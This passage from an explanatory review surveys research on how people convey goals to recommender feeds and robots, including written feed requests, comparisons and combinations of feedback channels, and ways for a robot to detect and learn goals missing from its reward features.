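The last step is fast enough for the request to influence the shortlist as well as the final order, which matters because reordering can't help if the shortlist contains only arguments. Carroll and colleagues estimate that with ten million items and a thousand simultaneous requests, their method would need at least 100 million times less computation than direct judging. In their experiments, they combined each film's positions in the two rankings, after finding that adding the raw scores worked less well.

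The first experiment tested how far written requests could move a feed. For pairs of people from a film-rating database, a language model tried to make one person's recommendations resemble the other's, using genre and decade filters with or without written requests. Adding requests closed 30 to 45% of the gap that remained with the best filters alone.

They then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with filters alone and eight minutes with filters and written requests, in varying order.

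| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to express preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Ease of control (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" could be due to chance. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests improved control without reducing engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a modest reduction.

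The study is closer to a test of a good search tool than of a feed. The participants were film enthusiasts with a specific task, and the weight on the request was 0.995, which left their past behaviour almost no influence. The films were mostly well known, so the language models' training data probably included text about them. New posts from strangers in a feed would be harder to rank. The ranking also puts the best matches first without removing poor ones. A request for films with a green ogre returned two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

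### Written requests on Threads, Instagram and YouTube

Social platforms have begun to offer something similar to ordinary users. Threads launched Dear Algo in February 2026 after a test, and its users make requests by writing public posts. Meta suggests using it to see more posts during a live basketball game, or fewer about a TV show the user hasn't caught up on. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that the feed should ideally change within minutes of a request's approval. Posts that appear because of a request carry a label saying so. Users can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed.

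Instagram's version is private. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), users see a summary of the topics the system infers they care about most, and they can type in others that they want more or less of. The feature began in December 2025 with Reels, the app's short videos, and reached the Explore page in April 2026 and later the main feed. The summary itself could be useful, because a user who finds "celebrity arguments" at the top learns what the system has inferred from their clicks.

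YouTube began testing a similar feature a week before Threads did, according to Social Media Today, which doubts that many people will use either. At Cunningham and colleagues' earlier workshop, some participants hoped that language models would make controls more flexible, but others also doubted that many people would write full sentences when so few press a button.

The companies have so far published more detail about how these features work than about their measured effects. Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists Dear Algo and Your Algorithm among about two dozen tools but gives no figures for how many people use them or how much they change a feed. The CTRL-Rec study's results are encouraging for the general idea, but it tested a different system, using films.

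A request's usefulness also depends on how long it lasts. Requests on Threads last three days, though Hayes said that could change. That is about right for a basketball tournament, but someone who always wants fewer arguments in their feed would have to post about 120 requests a year. Meta also lets users snooze suggested posts for 30 days.

Hayes added that if people engage with a lot of what a request brings them, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing it. After the three days, then, what the system shows depends on clicks. If the owner asks for baking lessons, watches two of them and then spends an hour on an argument that appeared anyway, the system will probably go back to showing arguments.

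## Experiments that compare and combine channels

To compare channels fairly, researchers must keep the goal and task the same and change only how the person communicates. Recruiting people for every combination would take a long time, so most studies simulate them. Researchers choose a reward function, generate the signals that someone with that goal would give, train a system on those signals, and score its behaviour with the original reward function.

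### Six kinds of feedback on ten tasks

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of feedback on six simulated bodies learning to walk, hop or swim, a robot arm sweeping an object into place, and three driving problems. The system learned from about 10,000 signals of each kind.

| Feedback | What the simulated person supplied |
|---|---|
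| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of up to 50 steps |
| Comparison | The better of two such stretches |
| Demonstration | A stretch performed by an expert program |
| Correction | An expert's better version of a stretch the learner had performed |
| Description | A value for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Comparison of descriptions | The better of two such groups |

The two kinds of description generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. In three tasks, some kinds of feedback produced a system as good as the expert. For the swimming robot and a four-legged "ant", training on the true reward worked much better than any kind of feedback.

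The simulated descriptions had an advantage that real ones would lack. Each gave the average true reward for a small group of similar moments, whereas a rating gave one number for up to 50 steps, and the system had to work out which steps accounted for it. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 10,000 descriptions would need 28 hours and would have to know the average reward for every group. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect.

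They then added random errors to the rewards underlying the signals, which flipped close comparisons more often than clear ones. In the two walking tasks they describe in most detail, the errors hurt ratings and comparisons most and descriptions less. The reward functions learned from demonstrations initially matched the true reward less closely but changed less when errors were added. Moderate errors in corrections sometimes even improved the trained system, perhaps because they kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

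Reward functions that correlated more strongly with the true reward did not reliably produce better performance. The simulated ant did poorly with reward functions that correlated strongly. A simulated humanoid trained on demonstrations came near the expert's level with a reward function that correlated only weakly with the true one, which suggests that a learned reward function can train an agent well without measuring the goal accurately.

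Metz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of all six reward models. This combination matched the best single channel for one walking robot but did no better than the average channel for another. In an early trial, pairs of channels that left out corrections did better than either channel alone, so adding a weak channel can cancel the benefit of combining good ones.

### One reward function from four channels

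Averaging reward models after training ignores how much evidence each one rests on. *MAVRL* instead learns a single reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. Each channel has its own formula for how probable a signal is under a given reward function, and the method multiplies these probabilities:

$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(r)\prod_m P(D_m \mid r)$$

where $D_m$ is all the feedback from channel $m$. In the opening section's example, one low demonstration raised the robot's estimate that the owner cares about height from 50% to 82%, and one low pick in a comparison raised it to 64%. Together they raise it to 89%. Nobody has to decide how many comparisons a demonstration is worth, because the formulas settle it. They can settle it wrongly, though, if they misjudge how reliable the person is.

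An exact calculation would be impractical for large problems, so *MAVRL* trains a neural network to estimate the reward of each situation and how uncertain that estimate is. On small grids, the estimates had a different gap for each channel:

| Channel | What the system learned | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Rewards along the expert's path | Most of the grid away from the path |
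| Comparisons | Rough values over a wider area | Whether a busy square was valuable or just on the way |
| Ratings | Where the goal was | The value of the squares around it |
| Stops | Which areas were bad | Where to go instead |

The main test used three grids and three standard control problems: swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a system trained on the true reward.

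| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 |
| Grid with rare rewards | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 95 |
| Acrobot | 74 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| CartPole | 92 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 94 |

No single channel was best everywhere. All four together averaged 98, compared with 89 for demonstrations, the best single channel on average. But demonstrations combined with stops also averaged 98, so most of the benefit came from adding one well-chosen channel. Learning from the channels jointly also mattered, since averaging separately trained reward models scored only 55 on the cliff grid.

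### The same number of signals

The combination in that table had far more data than its rivals. On the grids it used 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, while the demonstration-only system had just the one. *MAVRL*'s developers therefore ran another test in which every system had the same total, 64 signals for most tasks and 256 for LunarLander. They limited demonstrations to about 16 on the grids and 32 elsewhere. Acrobot and CartPole became too easy to separate the channels, with every score above 97. The other results were:

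| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Demonstrations and ratings | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 45 | 62 | 17 | 99 | 62 |
| Grid with rare rewards | 70 | 61 | 65 | 15 | 88 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 75 | 45 | 59 | 42 | 56 | 46 |
| LunarLander | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 101 | 112 |

When the total amount of feedback was equal, the advantage of using all four channels nearly disappeared. On two of the grids, the combination scored below comparisons alone, and in LunarLander no combination beat demonstrations alone. Stops had looked strong on the grids because there were 256 of them, but with 64 they were the weakest channel. Demonstrations and ratings still worked very well together on two grids, which is the best evidence here that one channel can supply information another lacks.

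Some of these differences could be chance, since many of the grid scores have a standard error of around ten points. Tuning also had a large effect. The developers tried 125 to 200 settings for each system, including different ways to divide the signals among channels, and kept the one that scored best by the true reward. A four-channel system could have drawn nearly all its signals from demonstrations and ratings, so it probably scored low on the cliff grid because the search missed a good division. A designer working with a real owner could not run this search, because it requires knowing the true reward.

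Equal numbers of signals also do not require equal effort. If setting up and guiding a demonstration takes two minutes and a rating takes 15 seconds, 16 demonstrations take 32 minutes of the owner's time and 64 ratings take 16 minutes. A fair test for the owner would give each channel the same number of minutes, and it could rank the channels differently.

### Corrupted signals

*MAVRL* also tested what happens when a channel is much less reliable than the system assumes. For comparisons, the system assumed a $\beta$ of 5, which means that a person picks the better of two options 99% of the time when it is better by one point. The simulated person's $\beta$ was 0.01, which makes their choices almost random.

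| Corrupted channel, with all four in use | Cliff | Rare rewards | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Comparisons | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| Ratings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stops | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Demonstrations | 38 | 50 | 73 |
| All four | 43 | 50 | 54 |

The uncorrupted channels made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. On the first two grids, corrupting the demonstration alone did about as much damage as corrupting every channel. A likely reason is that the system treated every step of the demonstration as the choice of a near-perfect expert. That assumption makes a good demonstration very informative, but it also lets a bad one outweigh many other signals.

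The developers could not make the four corruptions equally severe, which affects the ranking. On the cliff grid, corrupted demonstrations reduced the score of a demonstrations-only system by 81%, while corrupted ratings reduced the score of a ratings-only system by 28%. The demonstrations may therefore have done more damage partly because they were more severely corrupted. A designer who doubts the demonstrator's skill can give demonstrations a lower $\beta$, so that other channels can outweigh them.

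### Demonstrations early, comparisons later

The value of a channel also depends on what the system has already learned. Jeon and colleagues tested this with simulated people and a robot that crossed grids of coloured squares. The robot had to learn how much the person valued each of three colour components. In each of ten rounds it could request a demonstration or a comparison, and it chose whichever it expected to leave the smallest set of possible reward functions.

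Demonstrations narrowed the set quickly at first but soon stopped helping. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed it further. A robot that could use both narrowed the set quickly at first and kept narrowing it after demonstrations stopped helping.

The cup example shows why more demonstrations can stop helping. Suppose the robot tracks height and knows that each extra move loses 1 point, but not whether each high position loses 2 points or 4. The best path across the table stays low either way, so another demonstration of it won't show the robot which penalty is right. The robot can instead ask the owner to compare a path that has one high position with a low path that takes three extra moves. The owner should prefer the shorter path if a high position loses 2 points, and the longer one if it loses 4. This comparison helps because it includes paths that no owner would choose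 to demonstrate.

*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) presents DemPref, a method in which the robot forms an initial estimate of the reward weights from demonstrations, then refines it by asking the person to choose between trajectories. Demonstrations come first because the robot can choose better questions after seeing them. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it is given, because the robot doesn't control its content.

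In simulations, one demonstration and ten questions worked as well as 30 questions without a demonstration in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with a robot arm. Adding the demonstration after the questions was consistently but only slightly worse, so having a demonstration mattered much more than when it came. With the arm, starting from three demonstrations worked less well than starting from one, because good demonstrations were hard to give and the poor ones led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

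### Questions people can answer

An earlier method, volume removal, chose questions for which the robot assigned every answer the same probability. Bıyık and colleagues proved that asking someone to choose between two identical trajectories is an optimal question by this standard, although the answer gives the robot no information. They used expected information gain instead, which equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty. If the robot considers the owner equally likely to pick either of two carrying trajectories, and the owner would also choose at random, the gain is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. If the owner would instead be 95% sure, the gain is $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$ bits.

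Bıyık and colleagues ran two studies with people. In the first, 15 participants taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low, a task close to the cup problem. They trained it once with five keyboard demonstrations, and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 questions. The researchers chose these numbers so that both methods would work about equally well for a simulated teacher.

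Human teachers judged the robot that asked questions significantly better at the task and preferred to train a robot that way. Many had struggled with the keyboard controls, and several of the robots that learned only from demonstrations didn't try to reach the goal. These robots had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which was closer to the robot in the test.

But participants did not find the combined method easier. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or 11 minutes of waiting in total, and it still used volume removal, so some questions were hard to answer. In the second study, people answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

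DemPref also decides when to stop asking questions. The robot subtracts a penalty from the expected information gain of each question and stops when the result is negative for even the best one. For example, if the penalty is 0.1 bits and the best question would supply 0.08 bits, the robot stops asking. It is hard to express a person's patience in bits. Bıyık and colleagues set the penalty by trial on simulated users, and real owners would differ in how many questions they tolerate.

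### What the choice of channel reveals

When several channels are available at once, the person also chooses among them. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and apply the choice model to it:

$$P(C_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta_0 V_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_0 V_j)}$$

$V_i$ is the average score of the behaviour that would result if a person with reward function $r$ used channel $i$, and $\beta_0$ measures how reliably the person picks the better channel.

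Suppose a robot is about to carry coffee over a laptop, and its owner can press stop or push the arm just past the laptop's edge. The robot assigns equal probability to the owner wanting a wide gap or a narrow one. Stopping scores 0 in both cases. The push scores −2 if the owner wants a wide gap, because the cup would still pass too close, and 1 if a narrow gap is enough. The owner presses stop. If the robot compares stopping only with doing nothing, it learns that carrying coffee over the laptop was bad but not how wide the gap should be. If it also compares stopping with the push, and $\beta_0$ is 1, the probability it assigns to the owner wanting a wide gap rises from 50% to 77%.

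In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, a robot crossed a grid containing lava, and a person could correct it or switch it off. The robot learned more when it also drew inferences from the person's choice of one channel over the other, and the benefit grew as people chose channels more reliably. When people chose at random, these inferences badly misled the robot, so Jeon and colleagues suggest not drawing them for people who choose channels poorly.

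Real people often choose a channel for reasons unrelated to the goal. For example, someone may press the stop button because they can't reach the robot's arm. People may also not know that a channel exists, and many of those surveyed about YouTube did not know about its "Not interested" button. A robot should therefore infer little from a person not using a channel unless it has seen them use it before.

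### Showing, telling and the cost of asking

In 2023, Dhara Yu, Noah Goodman and Jesse Mu compared language with demonstrations by training neural networks to teach other networks, varying task difficulty and teacher skill. Demonstrations worked better on the simplest tasks, but language did better as tasks became harder because the learners could apply what they learned from it to new situations.

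Yu, Goodman and Mu present their result as a prediction about human teaching, since no people took part in their study. Theodore Sumers and colleagues found support for part of it in experiments where people taught each other concepts. Language conveyed complex concepts more effectively than examples did. The learners in both studies could use the language they received, which a robot may not be able to do.

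If no channel is best throughout, the system can choose one for each question. In 2022, Tesca Fitzgerald and colleagues built INQUIRE, a method that compares the expected information from demonstrations, corrections, preferences and other queries, and lets designers set a cost for each. In their tests, it performed more consistently across tasks than methods that restricted the choice of query more.

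Accounting for the time each signal takes can change which one to request. If a demonstration is expected to provide 2 bits in two minutes and a comparison 0.4 bits in 15 seconds, the demonstration provides more information per signal, but comparisons provide 1.6 bits per minute and demonstrations only 1. The comparison is then the better request, at least until its expected gain falls below 0.25 bits.

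All these calculations assume that the system can represent the person's goal. Bıyık and colleagues' robot could learn to stay low because the researchers had already given it the gripper's height above the table as a feature. Without that feature, even a method that compared every channel would have no basis for choosing questions about height.

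## Goals the system does not yet represent

When a system does not represent a goal, what it is missing determines whether a person can reveal that goal to it, and through which channel.

### Sensing, features and attention

A system may be unable to sense what matters to a person, or may sense it but have no feature for it. It may also be able to represent the goal but never have considered it.

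The cup robot's reward function has no feature for the distance between the gripper and the table top. The robot could calculate this distance by subtraction, because it has the gripper's position and must also have the table top's position to avoid hitting it. If the owner instead wanted the coffee to arrive hot, an arm without a thermometer would have no data from which to build a feature.

A feed often lacks the data to tell contented users from hooked ones. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, session lengths alone could not separate the two groups. Survey answers and return visits measure something that session lengths do not.

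A large language model that plans a dinner can usually represent what the host wants. It can plan a different meal if the host says that a guest can't bear strong smells, but it may not take smell into account if nobody mentions it. It may also have no information about the guest, since a request for a dinner menu rarely says who is coming.

The host can fix this with one remark, or the model can ask. The robot needs a new feature, and the feed needs a new source of data.

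### Why more of the same data does not help

A reward function outside the system's hypothesis space starts with a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so that probability stays at zero however many pushes, ratings or demonstrations the system receives.

The remaining probabilities must still add up to one, so the robot becomes surer of something else. Suppose the owner pushes the cup down, and the robot has only two explanations, which it considers equally likely. The numbers are invented:

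| Explanation | Probability of such a push | Before | After one push | After two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner wants a shorter path | 0.02 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |
| The owner wants the cup away from the laptop | 0.001 | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| The owner wants the cup low (not in the hypothesis space) | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The robot ends up almost certain that the owner wants a shorter path, only because the other explanation is even worse. If its designers had given the right explanation a starting probability of 1%, that explanation would have reached 22% after one push and 82% after two.

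Averaged over the two explanations, the push had a probability of about 0.01. This low average is a sign of trouble, but the robot normally discards it. Someone pushing at random in one of eight directions would make the same push 12.5% of the time, six times as often as the better explanation predicts. Once Bayes' rule has divided by the average, a poor explanation can look just like a good one.

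A robot that keeps a full record of its uncertainty has the same problem. Bobu and colleagues point out that it infers which of its hypotheses might be correct but never checks whether any of them is.

### Detecting that nothing fits

Their remedy uses $\beta$, the number in the choice model that expresses how reliably a person picks the better option. Designers usually fix it in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it together with the reward function:

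$$P(r, \beta \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P(c \mid r, \beta)\, P(r, \beta)$$

where $c$ is the person's signal. If some reward function explains the signal well, a high $\beta$ becomes probable. If none does, the person looks as though they are acting at random, and the probability moves to low values of $\beta$.

In the example, suppose the robot considers both an owner as reliable as before and an owner who pushes at random, and gives all four combinations of owner and goal the same starting probability. After one push, it assigns a probability of 92% to the random owner but only 54% to the shorter path. After a second push, the probability of the shorter path falls to 51%, whereas the ordinary robot had reached 99.8%. The robot has learned almost nothing about the goal, as it should, and the low $\beta$ it infers is a sign that something is missing.

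After the warning, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the input and carry on. Ignoring it is a poor choice if the person was pushing hot coffee away from their face.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on demonstrations by 12 people, who guided a robot arm holding a cup past a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. The robot represented three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

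| What people were trying to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal, with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every goal |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, that the laptop mattered; from the others, low confidence in every goal |
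| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 together |

In the third row, some people's routes happened to avoid the laptop as well as their bodies. The robot had a feature that fitted those routes, so it inferred the wrong goal with high confidence.

In the last row, the robot had the right feature, but people's demonstrations didn't match its formula. The formula added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like noise.

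A low $\beta$ can therefore mean a missing goal or a clumsy demonstration. Here, more demonstrations helped distinguish the two. The 12 demonstrations near the table converged on one goal, while the 12 in the second row made the robot even less confident than a single demonstration had. More data of the same kind can therefore show that a goal is missing, but can't supply it.

Corrections need a faster method, because the arm is still moving. The robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount:

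$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the smallest sufficient one, $k$ is the number of joints the push acts on, and $\lambda$ is how much the robot assumes people dislike effort. Suppose an arm with seven joints does have a feature for height, $\lambda$ is 1, and the person's push has a squared strength of 10. If the push goes almost straight down, and one with a squared strength of 9 would have lowered the cup as far, $\hat\beta$ is 3.5. If it goes mostly sideways, and one with a squared strength of 1 would have lowered the cup as far, $\hat\beta$ is 0.39. Pushing sideways is an inefficient way to lower a cup, so the person probably wanted something else.

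Bobu and colleagues analysed single corrections from another 12 people, with different features removed from the robot's list. The estimate $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting. The robot can use these data to convert $\hat\beta$ into a probability that its features explain a push. It then multiplies the usual change in its weights by that probability, so at 10% a change of −2.1 becomes −0.21.

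In a final study, 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method left its behaviour significantly closer to the desired path than the usual method did. When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. In the survey, the choice of method significantly affected participants' ratings of unintended learning, but not their ratings of whether the robot had done the task properly or understood what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push that doesn't match any feature it has avoids learning something false but still carries the cup too high.

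A missing goal gets harder to detect as the hypothesis space grows. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with many hypotheses can often explain a signal fairly well even when the real goal is not among them, and so mistake the misfit for slight noise. Suppose the cup robot has a feature for distance from a ceiling lamp. A downward push fits that feature very well, and the error shows up only when the owner teaches the robot in a room where the lamp hangs somewhere else. Because each signal may fit some hypothesis, the robot may need many varied signals before no single hypothesis fits them all.

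Comparisons pose a different problem. If two carries differ only in height, the cup robot gives each answer a probability of one half whatever $\beta$ is, so no answer can lower its confidence. The probability that the owner picks the low carry 20 times in a row is then about one in a million, but so is the probability of every other sequence of 20 answers. The run is evidence only if the robot can compare this hypothesis with another, such as that the owner is following a rule for which the robot has no feature.

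### Teaching one feature at a time

A robot that has detected a gap can ask for help to fill it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, designed a kind of input for this, the feature trace. The person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the cup, the procedure would go like this:

1. The owner pushes the arm down. None of the robot's features explains the push well, so it asks for traces.
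2. The owner lifts the cup high above the table and lowers it to the surface, then repeats this from other starting points, about ten times in all.
3. The robot trains a small neural network that gives each position of the arm a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the value fall along every trace, from about 1 at the start to about 0 at the end.
4. The robot adds the network's output to its list of features, with a weight of zero.
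5. It goes back to the original push, which it can now explain, and uses it to set the new weight.

The training uses the same formula as a reward model, but compares the feature's values at pairs of arm positions instead of the scores of pairs of results. Every position on a trace should have a higher value than all the later ones. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 such pairs, so ten traces contain 7,410. The robot also treats all the starting points as equal to each other, and all the end points, which adds 90 pairs. These 7,500 pairs represent far fewer separate judgements, since one movement of the hand determines the order of every pair in a trace, but they still give the network far more to learn from than ten ratings would.

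Someone who knew the method well used it to teach a real robot arm six features, including distance from the table, keeping the cup upright and staying away from a person. The researchers then checked the learned values at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces. Most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The arm learned the hardest feature, which penalised passing between two objects, only roughly.

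A robot could also skip features and learn a reward function directly from its raw data, such as the positions of its joints and nearby objects. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, explain that this takes much more input, because a flexible network can find even more reward functions that fit the same demonstrations.

The 2021 experiments compared the two approaches on three tasks, each with one missing feature: distance from the laptop, from the table or from a person. One robot learned from up to ten traces plus corrections. The other learned from up to ten demonstrations, which the researchers chose to be as informative as possible and which contained more positions than the traces did. The robot that learned from traces came closer to the true reward function with every amount of data, and it improved as it received more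 traces, while the other robot showed no such trend. Paths planned with the trace-based reward functions also scored better on 100 new pairs of start and end points.

The gap exists partly because the system has to learn what matters and how to weigh it from the same demonstration. Demonstrations also stay in good positions, while a person giving a trace deliberately passes through bad ones. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that many more demonstrations might close the gap, but an owner would have to supply them.

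Twelve people who had not used the method before then taught three features in a simulator by dragging the arm with a cursor. The errors in their features were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Reward functions built on these features still beat the ones learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, although an expert had supplied the corrections that set the weights. The people who taught best were also more confident that they had succeeded, even before they saw the results. In the 2022 work, Bobu and colleagues also had people teach every feature from scratch, one at a time. The method still usually did better than learning from raw data, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

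All 12 participants in the simulator study had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. An owner at home would first have to work out what bothered them, and for something like comfort, they might not know where to begin a trace. The designers also had to choose whether to train the network on positions or orientations for each feature, because it picked up accidental patterns when trained on both.

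The robot can build a feature from traces using only what it senses. Ten traces over one table would also not show whether the owner meant height above the table or above the floor, so the owner would have to give some of them at a table of a different height.

### Adding goals through conversation

When a system understands language, the person can add a missing goal by mentioning it. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the assistance game, a formal model in which a robot helps a person towards a goal that only the person knows. Designers normally list the possible goals beforehand. In the open-universe version, the list can change during the interaction, and the reward is the number of current goals the robot has satisfied. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12 people and add that it mustn't contain dairy.

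Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue), uses language models to manage the list of possible goals. After a round of conversation, one model proposes new sets of goals the person might have, and the system removes sets that have become unlikely. Another model ranks the rest by comparing two sets at a time and picking the one that better fits the conversation. An action planner then works on the sets that ranked well enough or asks another question.

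The ranking turns wins and losses into an estimate of how often a set would win. A clear win adds 2 to a set's winning score $w$, a clear loss adds 2 to its losing score $l$, and a tie adds 1 to either the winning scores of both sets or the losing scores of both. The estimated win rate is

$$\frac{w+1}{w+l+2}$$

and the system acts on a set if this is at least 85% and the estimate is precise enough. Two wins without a loss give 83%, and three give 88%, so three are sufficient.

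A set could win its comparisons just by being better than other bad sets, as the shorter path did in the example with the pushes. GOOD has two safeguards against this. The model can answer that both sets are unlikely, which counts against both. The list also always includes a placeholder for goals that nobody has written down yet, which the model should prefer when the alternative is implausible. The placeholder doesn't identify the missing goal, but because of it the listed goals never have to account for everything.

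Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. A language model played the users, each with a written profile. One shopper was allergic to nuts, and another chose food by tarot readings, a preference that few designers would have put on a list. In two of the three domains, people also rated the outcome, for a set of trials with a small model:

| Method | Groceries: rating of the cart | Robot: rating of its actions |
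|---|---|---|
| Planner reads the whole conversation, with no list of goals | 65% | 44% |
| GOOD, with a model simply naming the likeliest set | 77% | 62% |
| GOOD, with comparisons between sets | 75% | 63% |

A language model did the judging for the main results. In every domain, including programming, at least one version of GOOD produced final results as good as or better than those of the planners without a goal list, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The gaps were larger for the robot and for programming than for groceries, where many different carts would satisfy the same shopper.

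GOOD's conversations were usually longer, so some of its advantage may come from asking more questions rather than keeping a list. The simulated users also had their preferences in writing and could state them when asked. The tests therefore show that conversation can add a goal the user already has in mind, which is easier than helping a person who hasn't yet noticed what bothers them.

### When teacher and learner see different things

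Words communicate only if speaker and listener can connect them to the same things. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) tested how much this matters with a game in which a learner had eight seconds to steer a character around a screen and collect objects. Circles earned points, triangles were worth nothing and squares lost points, while colour determined how many points were gained or lost. The learners could see the shapes and colours but had to work out the values.

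Each learner had a teacher who could see the values. After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent messages, and others played the same round while the learner watched. Half the teachers also saw the learner's screen with its shapes and colours. The rest saw only where the objects were and what they were worth. The table gives the average final scores of the 164 pairs:

| How the teacher communicated | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher did not |
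|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours barely helped. These teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which was no use in the next round. Not seeing the shapes and colours didn't hurt the demonstrators, because they could collect the valuable objects and leave the learner to notice that they were circles.

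Language was more precise than demonstration. Sumers and colleagues estimated what learners valued from their later choices. Only those who got messages from a teacher with the full view gave the right weight to the most valuable combination of shape and colour. Learners who watched demonstrations were more likely to pick up the general rule that circles were good, but missed the differences between colours. But messages could be too selective, as many teachers named the best objects immediately and mentioned the worthless triangles late or never.

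Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations and then correcting the details in words. This suits the cup's owner up to a point. If the robot can't connect "near the table" to anything it measures, the sentence fails as the messages did, while a robot that copies movements can still reproduce a low carry over the same table. But the learners in the game were people who could see the shapes and form the idea of a circle for themselves. The cup robot lacks the idea of height, and if it learns only by weighing a fixed list of features, a demonstration won't give it that idea either.

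### Whether large models remove the problem

A large neural network doesn't depend on a designer's short, possibly incomplete list of features. A language model can represent almost any goal that someone can write down, including choosing dinner by tarot. Even the planner without a goal list in Ma and colleagues' study scored 65% on shopping. If such a model controlled a robot, the owner could add a goal with one sentence instead of ten traces, provided the robot had learned to turn the sentence into movement.

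Evidence can also raise a very small starting probability, as long as it isn't zero. In the example with the pushes, the right explanation predicted each push 15 times as well as its nearest rival. Had it started at one in a million, it would have become the most probable explanation after five pushes. If a large model gives every expressible goal some probability, however tiny, a modest amount of evidence could be enough to make the right goal the most probable.

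That calculation only works if the system checks the goal against the evidence. No system can check every goal that could be written down, so a method like GOOD checks those its language model has generated. A goal the model never generates has no influence on the system's behaviour, just as if its probability were zero.

Ma and colleagues have some evidence that generating candidates is harder than ranking them, and ranking can't recover a right answer that was never generated. They tested their ranking methods on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, comparing pairs found it every time. But when a model had to generate ten candidates itself, the same method was right 33% of the time, no better than a model that answered directly (37%). The models were small, and stronger ones would probably propose better candidates. The questions also weren't about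 anyone's wishes, so a failure could mean that the model didn't know the answer rather than that it overlooked a goal.

Bobu and colleagues argue that making a model more complex does not remove the problem, because no model is sure to cover every reason a person might have. They favour richer models but expect that a system will always need a way to notice what it hasn't learned yet. Their warning about noise applies especially to networks with billions of parameters, which can fit nearly any set of ratings. The tests behind that warning used a robot arm with three features, so they don't show how often large models make this mistake.

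Making a model larger doesn't make up for information it never receives. If users rate advice before they see its results, a larger model would predict those ratings more accurately but be no better at determining whether the advice was good.

Large models therefore make it much easier to act on a goal once somebody has named it. There is only weak evidence that they will think of an unmentioned goal, so the oversight channel still matters for introducing new ones.

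### What each channel can reveal

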